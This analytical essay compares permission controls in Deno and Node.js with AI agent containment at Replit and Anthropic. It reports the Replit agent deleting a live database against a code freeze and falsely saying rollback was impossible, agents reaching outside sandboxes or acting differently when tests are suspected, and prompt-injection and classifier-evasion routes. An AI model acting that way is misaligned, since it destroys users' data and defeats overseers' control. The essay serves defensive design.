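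Only about 3% of the packages with instructions recommended allowing everything, but some of the category flags grant nearly as much access. Deno's developers warn that permission to start other programs is effectively full access, because those programs run outside the sandbox. The instructions for 148 packages recommended granting that permission without naming the programs. AlHamdan and Staicu point out that code with permission to write anywhere can also escape the sandbox, by writing to the startup files that NVIDIA's team warns about.

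The study covers the examples that package authors wrote, and users may have typed narrower flags. Authors can't know which folder or website a user will need, so their examples probably lean toward broad flags. Theobald (2026), in *Secure by Default?*, an article from the research center where AlHamdan and Staicu work, says that many developers grant broad permissions for convenience. That's plausible, but the study didn't observe anyone running a program. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) argues that Deno's approach leaves developers no option but to adopt security, but they can opt out by typing `-A`.

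AlHamdan and Staicu blame the broad permissions mostly on the difficulty of writing narrow ones. A precise policy might need dozens or even hundreds of command-line entries. Developers also have trouble knowing what to include, because much of a program's behavior comes from packages they didn't write. Only 237 packages used the network in their own code, but 2,714 used it either directly or through their dependencies. The package `open`, for example, opens a web page in the user's browser. On Windows it only needs permission to start another program, but on Linux it also has to read a file, because one of its dependencies checks which kind of Linux it is on. The package's README didn't mention this.

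Narrow permissions didn't always work as users expected, either. Deno fetched imported code before it applied permission checks. A malicious program with permission to read and write files, but not to use the network, could put the contents of a password file into a web address, then edit its own source file to import code from that address. The next time the program ran, Deno would contact the address and send the data to the attacker. After AlHamdan and Staicu reported the problem, Deno limited imports to a short list of hosts by default.

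Deno made narrow permissions easier to use in version 2.5, which lets developers save a named set of permissions in a project's configuration file. It can also log every permission a program uses. Yet the sample project in the same announcement starts its tasks with `-A`, which grants all permissions. Version 2.6 added an option to make forbidden files appear missing, because some packages can handle a missing file but crash when Deno refuses access. The same release introduced `dx`, a command modeled on the familiar Node.js command `npx`, which runs packages with all permissions unless the user specifies otherwise.

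### Where Deno's permissions worked

MacWright (2026), in *I was a fan of Deno's security model*, describes a much better experience at Val Town, a company that runs its customers' JavaScript. Val Town first used a JavaScript tool called vm2 as a sandbox, found it inadequate, and switched to Deno. The company turned off Deno's permission prompts from the first day, never let customers' code start other programs, and supplied an artificial set of environment variables. MacWright writes that Deno's flags never caused a security problem there.

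This is one former insider's account, but Val Town ran strangers' code, so it had good reason to check whether the flags worked. MacWright thinks the questions are useful mainly for learning which permissions a program needs, so that a developer can write them into its configuration. Val Town could also choose one strict policy for all its customers, while an individual developer has to work out a new policy for each program, often under pressure to get it running.

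Deno never became popular enough to replace Node.js. In October 2026, Deno announced that it was joining Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Willison (2026) reports in *Deno is joining Cloudflare* that the team will end its work on Deno after another year of fixes and updates. Dahl explained that the need to run Node.js packages had forced Deno to behave exactly like Node.js, and that "marginal performance or UX or security benefits are not enough". Safer defaults didn't attract enough users to overcome the advantage of an established platform, but Deno differed from Node.js in many other ways, so people didn't necessarily reject the permissions.

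### The permission model in Node.js

Node.js appeared in 2009, and its package registry, npm, now hosts more than two million packages. Willison dates the Node.js permission model to version 20, released in April 2023. The maintainers declared the model stable in version 22.13 in January 2025.

Node.js's permission model is off by default, and without it a program has all the access of the person running it. Node.js' *Permissions* explains that the `--permission` flag restricts access to files and the network, and stops the program from starting other programs or loading compiled add-ons. Other flags restore each kind of access. A user can allow particular folders but not particular websites, because network access is either on or off. The model is therefore a weak control on outbound traffic for any program that needs the network.

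Existing packages limited what the Node.js maintainers could do, because turning the permission model on for everyone would presumably break a large share of programs as soon as they tried to read a file. Even people who choose to use it run into trouble. For example, `npx`, which downloads and runs a package, will probably fail straight away with `--permission` unless the user grants access to the folder where npm stores its downloads, because Node.js needs permission to read the package's own files.

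Another problem is that some packages include compiled code, written in languages such as C++, that can call the operating system directly and bypass permission checks in the JavaScript layer. Node.js blocks these add-ons unless the user allows them, so a program that depends on one either doesn't work or runs without a secure boundary. Deno has the same problem with compiled code.

Node.js also has an audit mode, which records the operations that the permission model would have blocked but lets them continue. Developers can run an existing application in this mode to find out which permissions it needs before they enforce any limits.

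The Node.js maintainers compare the permission model to a seat belt that keeps trusted code from changing the wrong file by accident, and they state that malicious code can bypass it. For example, a program can follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) out of a folder it has permission to use. Even a program with no permissions can make another Node.js program belonging to the same user open its debugging interface. The maintainers tell anyone who needs to prevent this to use separate user accounts or other isolation in the operating system.

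npm announced in June 2026 that its next major version would stop running packages' installation scripts automatically, because attackers had been using them to spread malware. In *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet*, NodeSource welcomes the change but predicts that attackers will instead put malware in the code that runs when a program loads the package. It recommends Node.js's permission model and broader sandboxing as the defense. The permission model might stop a careless attacker, but given the maintainers' own warning, it can't be the only protection.

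### Existing, being on, and fitting the work

A control has to exist, be on by default, and fit ordinary work well enough that people leave it on. Java had its Security Manager from the first release, on for applets, which needed little access, but off for ordinary applications, which needed much more. Deno had permissions early and turned them on by default, but narrow permissions were often awkward to write. Node.js had no permission model for its first 14 years, and the one it has now is off by default.

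The poor fit of Java's Security Manager seems to have come before its lack of library support. The maintainers left it off because it was slow and complicated, so library developers had little reason to make their code work with it. If the maintainers had turned it on for everyone, many developers would probably have just granted `AllPermission`.

A control is easier to fit when one team can set it for many users, as Val Town did for its customers and Google did for web pages in Chrome. A company that sells a customer-service agent can do the same, because it knows which tools the agent has. A coding agent is more like a program run with Deno, since each project needs different files, packages and websites.

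A team can also find out what access its agent needs by logging what the agent does. To encourage developers to take the Security Manager seriously, OpenJDK considered turning it on with every permission granted and logging the checks. It dismissed the idea as not sensible. Node.js and Deno now both offer such logs. They are probably more useful for a prototype than they would have been for Java in 2021, because a prototype's developers can still change its tools to need less access.

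For code that may be hostile, all three projects recommend isolation outside the language, in the operating system, a container or a virtual machine. That supports the NVIDIA team's argument that checks inside an agent's harness aren't enough.

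## Replit: separating test and live databases after a deletion

Replit is a website where people, many of whom have never programmed, build apps by describing them to an agent. The agent writes the code and sets up a database, and Replit hosts the finished app. Like Val Town, Replit can choose one set of limits for all its customers. But after the agent's release in September 2024, a typical app had a single database, where the agent experimented and the app's customers stored their real data. Replit began separating test and live databases in July 2025, the month its agent deleted a customer's live data.

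### The deletion

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, and was using Replit to build an app for it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) dates his first blog post about it to 12 July. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his later posts. On 18 July, he wrote that the agent had deleted the production database (the one behind the live app) the day before, and had already been ignoring code freezes before then.

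On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. His confirmation is the best evidence of the deletion, because Replit had a strong incentive to dispute it. The exact sequence of events is less clear. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem to establish it. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin hadn't published the full prompts, and thought "production" overstated the status of a quickly built test project. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, but outsiders can't check what was in the agent's prompt when it acted.

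### What the agent wrote about itself

Many of the details come from the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions. It wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission, and that this had destroyed records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty.

The record counts are probably about right, since SaaStr repeats them in its own account and could have checked them after recovering the data. The command is also plausible, because in many projects `db:push` changes a database's structure to match the code, which can delete tables. There is much less reason to believe the agent's claim that it panicked. A model asked why it did something will produce a convincing explanation, and nothing in the reports connects this one to what happened inside the model. According to Fortune, the agent also wrote that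 it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days.

The agent falsely told Lemkin that Replit couldn't roll back a database and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had described the feature two months earlier on the website of Neon, which supplied Replit's databases. Each checkpoint saved the code and the data together. Users could typically go back up to seven days, so the loss might have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent for another week.

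SaaStr calls this deception. Masad said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation, which seems enough to explain it, because models often invent facts to fill gaps in their knowledge. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such answers.

### Why the freeze didn't hold

Lemkin's code freeze was behavioral guidance, an instruction in a conversation, although some reports make it sound like a setting he had switched on. SaaStr says that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce a code freeze.

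The agent's workspace was connected to the live database. Replit apps find their database through a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which holds its address and password. There was only one database, so the workspace and the published app both connected to it. In the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user describes discovering this when a test sign-up in the workspace appeared among the live app's records.

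The access paths before and after the fix look like this:

```
One database
  agent's workspace --- read and write ---> the app's database
  published app ------- read and write ---> the app's database

Separate databases
  agent's workspace --- read and write ---> development database
  agent's workspace --- read only --------> copy of production database
  published app ------- read and write ---> production database
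```

A sandbox around the agent's files wouldn't have blocked its access to the live database, because the agent was supposed to have that database connection. Replit had announced such a sandbox in May 2025 to stop the agent from erasing key files, according to Plushcap's *May 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog.

### The changes Replit announced

In a post on 20 July, Masad promised separate development and live databases and said Replit had started rolling them out over the weekend. This is a structural control because the workspace is connected to the development database, so commands run there reach that database whatever the model decides.

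Replit's speed is a little misleading, because it had begun separating the databases before the deletion. Its May announcement listed separate databases among the coming features. In the forum thread *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a reply invites users to join a beta test of the split and links to a 2 July post by Vic Kim, who was running the test. The deletion seems to have sped up this retrofit. On 21 July Replit launched the split as a beta for new apps.

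Masad also pointed to one-click restoration, which already existed. Replit presented an improved version on 29 July, and Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) describes it as capturing the entire state of a project. Restoration reduces lasting damage but doesn't stop the agent from doing anything, so it isn't strictly a structural control. It also works badly with a single database, because going back to a checkpoint discards everything after it, including any orders a shop has received since then.

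Another fix, a form of behavioral guidance, made the agent search Replit's documentation before answering. The search puts correct information into the prompt, and the model will probably use it.

The planning-only mode is harder to classify. Replit released it as Plan Mode and said, in an announcement excerpted by PulseAugur, that users could discuss ideas and outline tasks in it without changes to their code. Plan Mode is a structural control if the harness withholds the editing tools, but only an instruction, like the code freeze, if a prompt tells the model not to edit. The announcement does not explain how the mode prevents edits. SaaStr's complaint holds either way, because a user who wants the agent to keep building one page while leaving the rest alone has to leave Plan Mode, and then nothing enforces the freeze.

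### How changes reach the live database now

Separating the databases means that changes to the database structure in development, which engineers call migrations, must also be made in the live database. For example, if the agent adds a "phone number" column to the customer table in development, the new code needs the same column in the live table, which holds real customers' records. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that developers had to carry these changes over by hand under the beta.

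By December 2025 Replit had automated the process. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* summarizes how. The company chose to have a fixed program, adapted from an existing tool called drizzle-kit, write the migrations instead of the agent. Replit's documentation sets out the current sequence:

1. The user and the agent change the development database as they like.
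2. When the user publishes, drizzle-kit works out the differences in structure between the two databases.
3. Replit flags any change that could remove data, and the user can test the app against a temporary copy of the live database with the changes applied.
4. Replit applies the changes to the live database after the user approves them.

The fourth step is an approval gate, which has the usual weakness of relying on a person to read a warning properly, so the live data is still only partly protected. If the agent renames a table in development, Replit asks the user to confirm that it is a rename. A user who answers wrongly loses the data in the table, and many of Replit's users have little basis for judging the question.

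According to Replit's documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. For most apps, it can still read the live data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. This access is useful for finding bugs, but making the copy read-only doesn't keep the data confidential. Anyone who fills in a sign-up form on the live app can also write text that the agent may later read, which makes prompt injection possible.

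Separating the databases removes the agent's direct route to live data, which it took in July 2025, but other routes remain. Some users connect an outside database by saving its password in Replit's Secrets tool. Replit's split doesn't cover that database, and the agent can presumably change whatever the password allows. The agent also writes the code of the published app, which has write access to production. A badly written cleanup routine could delete customer records as soon as the user published it, though a test in development might catch it first.

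Users can restore the production database to an earlier point in time. Replit's *Production Databases* says that this restores only the data, and that users have to roll back and republish the app separately.

### Moving the older apps

In July 2025 Replit said it would automatically move existing apps to separate test and live databases, with no work for their owners, but this turned out not to be true for some apps.

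Some apps didn't get a production database unless the owner turned it on. In the thread *How to get PRODUCTION database?*, the owner of an app built in July 2025 could find only a development database and had been using an outside one for live data. The solution was to tick a checkbox in the advanced publishing settings. The documentation still tells owners of apps on the older infrastructure to turn on the production database themselves.

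Copied apps were much harder to handle. Replit lets people "remix" an app, which means copying it and building on the copy. Under the old system, the copy kept the original's `DATABASE_URL`, so two apps, possibly with different owners, could write to the same database. Replit warned in its migration guide that it would shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, and that owners who hadn't moved by then risked downtime or permanent data loss.

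An owner whose data was only in the shared database had to export it with a command-line tool, delete the old connection from Secrets, import the data into the app's own development database, and publish again with a new production database. That is a lot of work for someone who chose Replit to avoid it. The guide suggested a maintenance window if customers were still using the app.

The shutdown came almost eleven months after the beta launch. Replit was also moving its development databases from Neon to its own servers during this period, so the separation doesn't account for all of the delay or disruption. But the shared connections came directly from the original design, and every remix had added another one for Replit to undo.

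### Whether the split could have come first

Separate databases were ordinary practice long before agents. Lemkin recalled that around 2005 a chief technology officer's first rule was that nobody should ever touch the production database. SaaStr admits its team never considered that the test and live databases might be the same. In December 2025 Replit's engineers called the separation fundamental to safe software development. Another post on the company's blog that month said they had learned early in building the agent that giving it direct access to a database was risky, because it might irreversibly alter or drop the database.

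So Replit knew about the danger and had a standard remedy available. Early on, it made the agent's changes reversible. This made sense for prototypes, because beginners could experiment freely and undo mistakes without knowing anything about databases. It was much less suitable once an app had customers, and Replit let users turn a prototype into a live app by pressing a button.

The case for waiting to separate the databases is that a single database kept the product simple. The agent could add a column and the app would work immediately, without a migration. Replit's engineers pointed out that their users might not know what a migration is or why anyone would want two databases. Developers at an ordinary company can learn the procedure, but Replit had to build software to handle it for its users, and automating the first version took until December 2025.

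Users' reactions partly support this argument. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who accepts the reasons for the split still finds it annoying during rapid development and asks for the old arrangement back. Another user suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would undo the protection completely. In *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, a user who loves the separation complains that the development database stays empty, so there is nothing realistic to test with. A contributor to *Change Management on Deployed Apps* thinks Replit gave people the tools without explaining why or how to use them. These are a few forum posts, and people with no complaints rarely write them.

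Other users had wanted separate test and live databases before Replit offered them. Earlier in *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, one user warned that running an untested migration on live data could destroy a database, and asked Replit to separate the environments automatically. Support staff had told another user to create a second project and copy the code across, which kept the databases separate but gave up the simplicity that Replit was selling.

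Using a single database is simpler, which is a strong reason to do it before anyone uses an app but a much weaker one after publication. Replit now creates the production database when the user first publishes, so a beginner with a prototype still has one database and no migrations. Replit could have separated the databases at publication from the start, even if later changes required a clumsy manual process. It released roughly that design in July 2025. Some users would have found the process too hard and gone elsewhere, but Lemkin's agent would have had no live data to delete, and far fewer apps would have needed moving to separate databases.

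## Claude Code and Claude Cowork: approval prompts first, a virtual machine first

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior. In one, Claude tried to run migrations against a production database, which is similar to what Replit's agent did. In another, it misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository. In a third, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager, because Claude was trying to help and did more than the user wanted.

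Two of Anthropic's products work on the user's own computer, but they started with different safeguards. Claude Code, a coding agent, launched with approval prompts and got a sandbox later. Claude Cowork, a newer product for general office work, ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from its first version. Comparing them isn't a clean experiment, because they have different users and Anthropic presumably applied what it learned from Claude Code when it built Cowork. But Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of what went wrong with each.

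### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

A coding agent needs a lot of access to be useful. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. The harness ran a few commands without asking, such as `echo` and `cat`, which only display text (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025).

Anthropic calls approval prompts the simplest possible defense, and they were a reasonable one for the product's first users, who were developers. Developers can read shell commands and know that `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it. They also already install software written by strangers several times a week. With approval prompts, Anthropic also doesn't have to know in advance which folders and websites each project needs, which Deno's users found hard to work out even for finished programs.

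Users developed approval fatigue within weeks. A developer who has approved forty harmless commands in a morning will probably give the forty-first only a glance. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of the prompts.

That approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and even a careful user would approve nearly everything. To measure inattention, Anthropic would have to count how often users approve commands they should have rejected, and it hasn't published such a count. The prompts are still inefficient, because users had to consider about 14 actions for each one they stopped.

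Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it is working. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for signs that the whole task is going wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but it only works if they notice the problem in time. Anthropic expects this to become harder as Claude writes more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

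An approval prompt also can't protect against anything that happens before it appears. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there, but it used to read the project's settings during startup, before asking. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could therefore set off a hook the stranger had put in those settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings. Deno's import flaw was similar, since Deno fetched imported code before checking permissions.

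### The sandbox of October 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A command in the sandbox can write only inside the project's folder, unless the user adds other locations. It has no network access by default. If it tries to contact a new domain, the user can refuse, allow the request once or allow that domain from then on.

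Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. An agent that could write anywhere could tamper with system files to regain network access.

Since the sandbox limits what a command can do, Claude Code can run most commands without asking. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. An unofficial summary of the announcement, *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), says the figure comes from use inside the company.

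The 84% reduction in prompts measures convenience, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting would achieve a 100% reduction while adding no protection. The sandbox has probably prevented some harm, because it blocks actions that a tired user might have approved. Users may also read the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic hasn't published data on either effect.

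Adding the sandbox to Claude Code later seems to have gone fairly smoothly, mainly because Claude Code could fall back on the old approval prompts. Some developer tools don't work in the sandbox. Anthropic names `docker`, which runs programs in containers, and `watchman`, which monitors files for changes. When Mozilla split Firefox into separate processes, it had to build wrappers for add-ons that no longer worked, whereas Claude Code can run an incompatible command outside the sandbox. Users can list commands that should always run outside it, and if another command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again without the restrictions.

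This lets existing work continue, but a user who habitually approves everything can remove the protection with one click. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt could lead to a command running outside the sandbox this way. If administrators turn the option off, only the listed commands can run outside the sandbox.

The sandbox has other gaps that reflect its late arrival:

- Users have to turn it on, with the command `/sandbox`.
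- If it can't start, for example because a Linux computer lacks the right software, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can make Claude Code stop instead.
- It covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop.
- Commands can still read nearly the whole disk, unless the user blocks particular folders.

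Anthropic doesn't explain why the sandbox is optional, but turning it on for everyone would have disrupted some developers' work and required many Linux users to install extra software first.

On the day it announced the sandbox, Anthropic also launched a web version of Claude Code, which runs each session in isolation on a remote server. Anthropic had no existing setups to preserve, so it could keep important credentials out of the sandbox from the start. When Claude uploads code to GitHub, for example, it has only a limited credential inside the sandbox. A proxy outside checks that credential and the request, including whether Claude is changing only the permitted branch, and then adds the real access token.

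The case for waiting to add a sandbox to Claude Code is fairly strong. Its first users could understand the approval prompts, and Anthropic could release a useful product without first solving the compatibility problems. But Seatbelt and bubblewrap existed long before Claude Code, so Anthropic could have offered the same optional sandbox at launch, with the same prompts for any command that couldn't run inside it.

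### Auto mode

Even with the sandbox, users had to configure access for each new tool, and anything that needed the network or the rest of the computer could still interrupt them with a prompt. Some turned off all the prompts. Anthropic later added auto mode, which gives these users a middle option: a model makes most of the approval decisions. OpenAI has also built an automated reviewer for Codex.

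An action in auto mode goes through up to three checks:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and any action that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. It suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because almost any action could get through under them.
2. It allows changes to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo with version control.
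3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow the action. This includes most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier in Anthropic's account is Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe, and the results because injected instructions usually arrive in them. For example, a file might contain an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website. The classifier would receive the request to post the passwords without the file, and that request doesn't match anything the user asked for.

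If Claude tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the job's identity or made it up, because it doesn't receive Claude's explanations or tool results. But in Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received both.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and go ahead. If the first stage blocks an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same information and makes the final decision. After a block, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

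Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use, since the first stage alone would wrongly block about one action in 12. But adding the second stage also lets more of the dangerous actions through.

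The 17% miss rate is based on about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them afterward, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that everybody missed. The engineers also used these 52 actions to tune the first stage, which could make the results look better than they would be on new cases. We can conclude that the classifier misses a substantial minority of overeager actions, but not whether a later version with a rate of 12% is really better, or how often a user should expect a dangerous action to get through.

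The figure for data theft is statistically more precise, but it comes from attempts Anthropic generated for the test. A real attacker could keep changing an attack until one version worked.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had authorized. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and Claude might then try to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorize it. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

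Auto mode also has a separate detector that scans tool results for injected instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning before Claude reads the results. An attacker therefore has to get past the detector and manipulate Claude into proposing an action that looks legitimate to a classifier that never received the attacker's text.

Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than turning off every prompt, but probably less safe than reading every command carefully. The company advises against using it in place of careful human review on critical infrastructure, and describes it as an extra layer inside a sandbox rather than a substitute for one.

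### Cowork's virtual machine

Approval prompts made less sense for Cowork. An office worker can't be expected to know whether to approve `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" from a folder and its subfolders. Anthropic concluded that Cowork needed a boundary that was always on and didn't depend on the user's judgment.

Anthropic had already used an even stricter boundary for claude.ai, its chat website. Claude runs code there in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's computer. That limits the damage Claude can do, but also how much it can help with files on that computer, such as a folder of spreadsheets.

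Cowork's first version ran in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), files and processes. On the rest of the computer, the machine could reach only the workspace folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed outside, and the machine received a limited token for each session. Cowork can also open a folder as read-only, or let Claude edit files without deleting them. Claude could still damage the chosen folder, but the damage would be limited to that folder unless the user added connectors to other services.

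The agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine too, so no program outside the machine could grant exceptions. In Claude Code, by contrast, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it.

Anthropic soon found that, with this design, Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. The company moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts any code that Claude runs. That seems mostly right, although a bug in the loop could now do more damage because the loop runs directly on the user's computer.

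Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. These are small programs on the user's computer that link Claude to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it could break them. Some couldn't run there because they had to work with software elsewhere on the computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats local connectors like any other software a user installs, and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. Chrome had to leave plug-ins outside its sandbox in 2008 for a similar reason.

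Another problem came up when companies evaluated Cowork. Many use endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software could detect that a virtual machine was running but couldn't inspect anything inside it, because the isolation that contained Claude also blocked the monitoring software. Administrators can export logs of what Claude did, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The company advises other developers to discuss the issue with customers early.

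Anthropic didn't get Cowork's architecture right the first time, even though it started with a strong boundary. The corrections were fairly easy, because both of the big changes moved a component out of the virtual machine. That gave the component more access and was unlikely to break anything that already worked. Mozilla, by contrast, had to take access away from Firefox's add-ons, and many developers had to rewrite theirs.

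### How data got out of each product

Anthropic's advice to design containment first draws on two incidents, one in each product.

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran a controlled phishing exercise on the company's staff. An employee received what looked like an ordinary request for help from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

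That rate measures how reliably one well-written prompt worked on Claude at the time, not how often phishing succeeds in general. Anthropic says the prompt worked because Claude's defenses are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, and in this case the user had typed the instruction. Auto mode probably wouldn't have helped, because its classifier treats the user's own messages as evidence of consent.

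Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. This is debatable, since a careful contractor might ask why a routine setup involves sending passwords to an outside address. Training could presumably make Claude more likely to ask too, but nobody could have relied on that in February 2026, whereas a structural control would have worked however convincing the message was.

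With its default settings, though, Claude Code's sandbox would have let Claude read the credentials, because it restricts reading files much less than writing them. Claude Code would have asked the user before connecting to the outside address, but an employee who believed the message might have approved. To prevent this, a company has to block Claude from reading the credentials file or set Claude Code to refuse unapproved addresses without asking. In Cowork's virtual machine, Claude could not have reached the credentials file unless the user had chosen the folder that contained it.

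After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system. Somebody then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

The other incident involved Cowork, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside report. Cowork's egress control allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, because the product can't work without them. An attacker could exploit this by getting a file into the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The egress control let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

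Cowork's boundary worked as Anthropic had designed it, but the design was wrong because Anthropic had thought of the list of approved addresses as a set of safe destinations. Approving an address lets the agent use every service there, and Anthropic's servers store files for anyone who has an account. Anthropic similarly warns Claude Code's users that approving all of github.com could give an attacker a way to get data out.

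To fix Cowork, Anthropic added a proxy that checks traffic to Anthropic's servers and accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Users don't seem to have had to change anything, probably because hardly anyone had a legitimate reason to use another account's key inside Cowork. On Replit, by comparison, owners of copied apps had to move their data by hand.

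Anthropic points out that the established parts of its systems, such as the virtual machine software, held up in these incidents. In Cowork, the failure was in a filter the company had written itself. This suggests that a team building a boundary early should use existing sandboxes where it can and have outsiders attack whatever it adds.

The two incidents aren't enough to tell which order is safer. Anthropic hasn't published how often either product causes harm, and attackers may have tried harder to attack one than the other.

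### How much Claude's behavior has improved

Behavioral guidance failed in both incidents, but Claude has become much harder to manipulate and more likely to respect limits. Claude Opus 4.7's results on the Gray Swan benchmark show that an attacker with only one attempt is unlikely to succeed, such as someone who plants a sentence in a web page and hopes that an agent reads it. Persistent attackers succeeded 5–6% of the time, which is harder to accept if the agent can reach anything valuable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports the company's best result so far on another external benchmark of injections hidden in the material an agent reads.

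An overeager agent can also exceed its limits without any attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. Few people can use Mythos 5.2, but the improvement extends to Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone and is the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

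O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe Siren, an Anthropic evaluation of this kind. It gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness and places something that would help finish the task, such as a file or a credential, outside the sandbox. Yang (2026) says in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, that Siren uses 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress that the task is urgent, but they never give the model permission to leave the sandbox. A stronger sandbox surrounds the whole test so that nothing real is at risk.

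Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification. Mythos 5 used what was outside without a reasonable justification in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in only 0.6–1.6%, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21–32%. That would matter to anyone who uses a sandbox to keep information private, because merely opening a confidential file can be a breach.

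Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better, but its researchers think training on examples and exercises involving boundaries probably helped. They caution that Siren's percentages don't estimate how often Claude misbehaves in real use, because the scenarios are designed to be tempting and the models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 also more often said it suspected a test than other recent Claude models did, and a model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave differently in real use.

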